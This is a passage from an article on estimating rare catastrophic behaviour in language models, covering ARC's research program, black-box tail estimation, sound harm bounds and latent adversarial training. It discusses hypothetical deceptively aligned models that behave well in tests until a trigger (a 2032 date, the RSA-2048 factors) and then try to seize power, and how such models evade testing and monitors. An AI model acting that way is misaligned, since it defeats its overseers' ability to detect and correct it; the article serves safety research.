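He also doubts that "what the model knows" has a clear meaning. It could refer to probabilities that training has built into the weights without the model reasoning about them, but after a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what this would mean for the ten-word question. It could also refer to a probability the model uses when it plans. In that case, he argues, the task is to extract one of the model's beliefs, and calculations over a whole distribution of inputs don't obviously help.

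### What methods without internals already do

In September 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced RARETRAP, which makes multilevel splitting work on text by generating each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these numbers into 40 points in the space of a language model's token vectors, then picks the token nearest to each point. A small change in the numbers may therefore alter only some of the tokens. At each stage, the method keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe responses and randomly changes their numbers.

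The method uses only the target model's responses. The tests covered ten open-weight models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 200 to 3,700 runs per estimate. They measured runaway length on all twelve models and extreme repetition on the open-weight ones. These are some of the estimated probabilities that a response reaches 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Prompts built from the model's own token vectors | Prompts built from those of Qwen3-0.6B |
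|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 55% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 0.034% |

The two columns differ greatly, which shows how much the answer depends on the choice of prompts. The prompts are artificial, so these numbers can't be used to predict how often users would see such responses. A safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where the paper compared them, but even the rarest event in the study has a probability of about 1 in 4,300.

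*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates the probabilities of rarer events, but for one prompt at a time and on a much smaller model, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. One of these events is a story that a standard readability formula rates as far too hard for children. The method is a random walk that rewrites the endings of stories and needs only the generated text. With a similar budget of about 400 million tokens, the walk reached events orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. Doubling the length of the walk changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the most extreme stories just repeated syllables like "ru", which the formula also scored as hard to read.

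The paper suggests combining such single-prompt estimates with a method from Anthropic that extrapolates from a few test prompts to a much larger set. This could extend the estimates from one fixed prompt to a realistic range of prompts.

Methods that use internals therefore have to beat these alternatives as well as naive sampling. That will be difficult when responses get worse gradually. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, RARETRAP could move through responses of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens on its way to 20,000. But when a model behaves normally until a rare trigger appears, there are no such intermediate steps in its output. Internals would be most useful in these cases, if they show that the model is close to failing before its responses do.

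### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

Importance sampling, QLD and mechanistic methods all give estimates rather than bounds. An estimate is a best guess that can be too high or too low, while a bound is a limit that the true probability can't cross, or crosses only with some small, stated chance.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful response. They search the tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds a token, and calculate the exact probability of every harmful response they find. If the search finds two separate harmful responses with probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-9}$, the total probability of harm must be at least $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Activations guide the search toward branches that resemble known harmful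 responses. If this guidance is poor, the bound will be lower but still correct.

In one test, Llama-3.2-3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, the search gave a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful responses, so it gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of about 0.05, with 95% confidence. The true probability could therefore be anywhere from about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to about 0.05, a range that spans a factor of more than 100,000.

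The guarantee also covers only what the judge counts as harmful. In this test, the judge counted a response as harmful if it mentioned any of three listed chemicals. The method assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. This is true for a word list, but a judge model's classification might change as the response gets longer.

Proving that a model meets a safety requirement takes an upper bound on the probability of harm, because a lower bound can only prove that the model fails. Nazeri and colleagues get their upper bounds from direct sampling. When none of $n$ responses is harmful, their formula gives an upper bound of about $3.7/n$, so showing that a probability is below one in a billion would take about 3.7 billion harmless responses to the same prompt. A tree search could also produce an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless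 responses and subtracting the total from 1. But to get that bound below one in a billion, the search would have to examine responses that make up all but a billionth of the total probability, which is too many to examine when responses are long.

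## Would better estimates make advanced AI safer?

Better estimates could make advanced AI safer if developers used them to train a model until its estimated chance of catastrophe was very low, and if a low estimate reliably meant a low risk. ARC proposes this mainly as a defense against models that behave well in every test but would cause harm later. No estimator yet works well enough to be used this way on a large trained model, and ARC accepts several of the objections to its plan.

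### The proposal

Xu's 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center illustrates the plan with an AI engineering assistant $M$, which receives a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. The assistant should never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Xu uses "catastrophic" only for things that must never happen even once, like the destruction of all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is seriously harmful but not catastrophic in this sense.

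The plan has five steps:

1. Build a catastrophe detector $C$ that flags catastrophic actions.
2. Choose an input distribution $D$ that is "wide enough", as ARC puts it, to give every possible deployment input some probability, even a tiny one.
3. Estimate the probability that an input from $D$ leads to a catastrophic action.
4. Adjust the model's weights to lower the estimate.
5. Adjust $D$ to raise the estimate again, and repeat.

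The last two steps pull in opposite directions, as in a game between an attacker who controls $D$ and a defender who controls $M$:

$$\min_M \max_D \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right].$$

A simpler plan would be to run the detector on every action and block the bad ones. Xu assumes that this would take too much computation, because a good detector might investigate each action at length. Blocking can also be dangerous in an emergency if there is no safe fallback.

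Xu would make the detector a weaker model that the developers trust, and give it several advantages. It could take more time than the stronger model, question that model about each part of its suggestion, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

### Why a model that passes every test could still have a nonzero estimate

A deceptively aligned model has harmful goals but behaves well during training and testing so that it can act on them later. Hilton gives the example of a model that infers the current year from its input, behaves normally until 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies in them and keep behaving well.

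Xu argues that even a very good deceiver will sometimes mistake a test for real use. Suppose the engineering assistant makes this mistake on one test prompt in a trillion and responds by suggesting a doomsday device. A million tests would have only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it. A harmless assistant could suggest a working doomsday device only by accident, and because such a plan is complicated, the chance might be $10^{-50}$ or less. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion could be used to tell the two assistants apart.

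So the estimates can be much cruder than the benchmark's scoring would suggest. But the argument works only if the detector's false alarms are rarer than the deceiver's mistakes, because more frequent false alarms would hide the difference between the two assistants.

A model could be dangerous without recognizing tests if it misbehaved at a constant rate that was too low to show up in training but high enough to cause harm in deployment, where it handles far more prompts. A good estimate of this rate on ordinary prompts would reveal the danger without a specially constructed distribution.

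### Lowering an estimate without an example of failure

Most current safety training needs examples of the failure it is meant to remove, and so does training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate. Developers have to find inputs that cause the failure and train the model on them, which ARC describes as essentially adversarial training. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is already zero and training can't lower it.

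An estimate based on activations or weights can be positive even if nobody has found a failure. If it also changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can reduce it. This would be a new way to make rare events less likely, and it is the main reason ARC prefers such methods despite their weaker results.

In Hilton's newspaper example, testers don't know who will be president in 2032 or what else the model will check, so they fill in the newspaper's details at random. Suppose the model checks six details, and each random choice has a 1 in 100 chance of passing. Only one newspaper in a trillion would pass all six, so the testers would probably never produce one. But an estimator that found the six checks inside the model could estimate the chance of passing each one, multiply those chances, and show that the model could reach the harmful branch, which training could then remove.

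*Latent adversarial training* already does something similar. It makes small changes to the activations in a middle layer to cause a bad output, and trains the model to behave well despite them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) found that this can protect image and language models against failures the developers have no examples of. It also found cases in which robustness training made models more vulnerable to new kinds of failure. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a version that aims the changes at particular harmful behaviors. ARC compares latent adversarial training to sampling from a simple activation model, made of real activations plus Gaussian noise. Unlike ARC's proposal, the method doesn't estimate a probability, so it can't measure how much risk remains. It may also miss a trigger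 whose activations are further from ordinary ones than the allowed changes can reach.

### The results so far

Matolcsi worries most that low-probability estimation may not work at all. QLD, the benchmark method closest to ARC's ideas, performed worse than importance sampling, which he considers a negative but inconclusive result for ARC's program.

ARC accepts the result but replies that search must fail in some cases, such as when a trigger is hidden behind a hash function. This doesn't show that another method will succeed in those cases, and nobody has demonstrated one that does on a trained language model.

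Xu had already identified a basic flaw in the approach his own post describes, which models the activations one layer at a time. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and stores the answer. A later layer computes the same function again and triggers an alarm if the two answers differ. The answers always match, so the alarm never goes off. But an estimator that doesn't track how the network computed the first answer would treat the two answers as independent coin tosses and put the chance of an alarm at 50%. Similar errors could arise with any model that repeats a computation to check the result. ARC hopes to avoid them by giving the estimator an explanation that covers the whole network at once, but it doesn't yet know how to find such explanations.

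### Can anyone construct the right distribution?

A uniform distribution over 1,000-token inputs is an easy way to cover every possible input of that length, but almost all of those inputs are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has a probability of about $10^{-4,700}$. Xu notes that failures on these inputs may also be unlike those that would occur in practice.

Matolcsi doubts that people can do much better. They would have to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave on some of them, without being able to name one. He suspects this is even harder than it sounds.

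Hilton's answer is to randomize the uncertain details, as with the newspapers. Only a few of the results need to be convincing. This seems a good answer when the testers already suspect what kind of trigger to look for, but it doesn't help much with triggers nobody has imagined. An audience member at Hilton's talk compared the problem to predicting, before ice cream existed, that humans would like it.

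The attacker in ARC's scheme wouldn't have to rely on imagination alone, though, because the estimates could guide its search. When a red team's prompt fails, the output often doesn't show how close the prompt came to succeeding. A good estimator would return a slightly higher probability for an input distribution slightly closer to the trigger, and an automated search could follow those increases. Xu describes a simple version in which the attacker chooses the mean and covariance of a Gaussian input distribution to maximize the estimate. Whether this would find realistic triggers in a language model is an open question.

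### What happens when a model trains against the estimate?

Training can lower an estimate by making the model safer or by making the estimate wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires two internal conditions, which are at first independent and each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The estimator multiplies these probabilities and correctly gets one in a million. Training then makes each condition ten times rarer, but also makes them always occur together. The estimator still multiplies the two probabilities, so its estimate falls by a factor of 100, to 1 in 100 million, while the true probability rises by a factor of 100, to 1 in 10,000.

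Matolcsi argues that the estimate must be extremely reliable before anyone trains against it. Xu acknowledges that it is hard to know whether best-guess estimates are reasonable, particularly under training.

ARC intends to solve this by updating the explanation throughout training, so that the estimator accounts for the new dependence as soon as it appears. Winer says the estimator also has to be mechanistic, because deception depends on how a network's parts interact, and a network can be deceptively aligned even though a single neuron can't. Winer wants to break the calculation into pieces simple enough to be harmless and independent enough that they "can't conspire". In the example above, the two conditions would not be independent enough once training had linked them.

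This describes what a robust estimator would need, but nobody has built one for a trained network, so the objection has no working answer. Matolcsi sees some promise in a less ambitious version, in which developers could try to lower the estimate without trusting it as a probability, and check by other means whether the model had improved. He thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful.

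### A trigger that no one can produce

Xu's argument relies on a model occasionally mistaking a test for the real signal, so it doesn't apply to an example that Matolcsi attributes to Paul Christiano. In that example, a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, then tries to seize power. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check any proposed factors with a single multiplication, so a test without the real ones will never trigger the behavior.

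If testers filled in random primes of the right size, each would have about a $10^{-305}$ chance of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate would be useless for training. If all other routes to catastrophe had a combined probability of $10^{-20}$, removing this trigger would lower the total by about one part in $10^{285}$, which is too small a change for gradient descent to act on.

One partial answer from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to define a distribution that nobody can sample from. For example, $D$ could consist of prompts that contain two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The definition is exact, even though nobody can write down such a prompt. An estimator that accounted for both the definition and the model's check could in principle determine that these prompts lead to catastrophe. ARC lists the ability to work from such definitions as a requirement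 for its scheme, but none of the methods tested so far can do this.

Testers would also have to think of the factors of RSA-2048 as a possible trigger. The model could instead wait for the solution to some other puzzle, or for an event that it can predict and the testers can't. Xu accepts that the basic method would miss such cases. He hopes the estimator could eventually predict future inputs as well as the model does, so that it would account for any opportunity the model was waiting for. Matolcsi knows of no proposal for how to do this.

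### The older problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information it has when people can't trust anything it shows them. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it, the information that it is gone may exist only inside the AI.

A model that is waiting for a signal presumably has some expectation of when the signal will come. Matolcsi argues that if the estimator has to extract this expectation, low-probability estimation leads back to the problem ARC started with. Xu agrees that the two problems are closely related.

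He also thinks estimation could help with the older problem. Even a skilled thief might get caught tampering once in a trillion attempts. Developers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the vault's AI to reduce it, without any examples of sophisticated theft. But the detector must have some chance of catching each kind of tampering. If the AI can use a method the detector can never catch, the estimate will be zero.

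To close this gap, ARC wants to add mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that seem harmless for an unusual reason. Camera footage normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond, and an explanation of the ordinary case might reveal when the picture has a different cause. With $A(x)=1$ for such anomalies, the Alignment Research Center would train the model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\right],$$

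which counts an output as bad if it looks catastrophic or if it looks harmless for the wrong reason. This addition needs a good explanation of the model too, so it depends on the same unsolved research.

### ARC's change of direction

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made outperforming random sampling its main goal. ARC writes that it previously had no particular standard for deciding when its estimates were good enough. The new goal is easier to test, but most of the work now concerns the average outputs of simple networks, a topic further removed from catastrophic behavior in language models.

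According to Winer's 2026 account of the plan, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still needs more than estimators. It needs tools that detect structure as training creates it, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a precise definition of good behavior to train toward. Real-world inputs are particularly difficult because, as *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges, some weights may have no explanation except that they match an average in the data. Similarly, the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess follows from the rules, but nobody can derive it from them in a few steps.

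Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain how a network behaves in training, use the explanation to predict its behavior in new situations, and train it on those predictions. He presents this as a backup in case existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20–30% chance.

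The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, so if gradient descent can produce a capable network, a similar search can explain it. He thinks the second assumption has a less than 50% chance of being true.

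He writes in the comments that, with a good explanation, one could estimate the chance that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. That probability should spike when a model starts trying to take over. He concedes that this approach would fail if the model could take over in a way no investigation would notice, and that solving that problem would take more philosophical work.

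### Can results on trained networks come in time?

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know by about mid-2027.

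The results on trained networks are far from what the plan needs. In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. The largest trained network in its AlgZoo collection that it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Christiano writes that explaining the collection would be a huge milestone, but the plan is meant for models with trillions of parameters.

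One commenter on his post reports using private code to calculate the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. The commenter says the result, 95.3019%, exactly matches the sampled accuracy. Sampling gives an accuracy reliable to that many digits only after tens of billions of runs, so an exact match suggests that the method may have sorted the errors in a sample by type instead of predicting how many there would be.

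The time available may be short. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites an OpenAI prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks this could take from several months to several years, and that superintelligence could follow within six months. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. On that schedule, superintelligence could arrive only months after ARC learns whether its approach works.

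AI could speed up ARC's research too. The organization is hiring someone to automate its technical work, and an OpenAI model has already disproved one of ARC's conjectures. But Christiano warns that AI systems may produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't sound, and that people may struggle to check it quickly enough.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less about it. The team is developing monitors that inspect a model's activations while it works. These can be useful without a full explanation of the network, but they can only catch a harmful plan once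 the model has started to think about it or act on it, whereas ARC wants to find the plan before any input triggers it.
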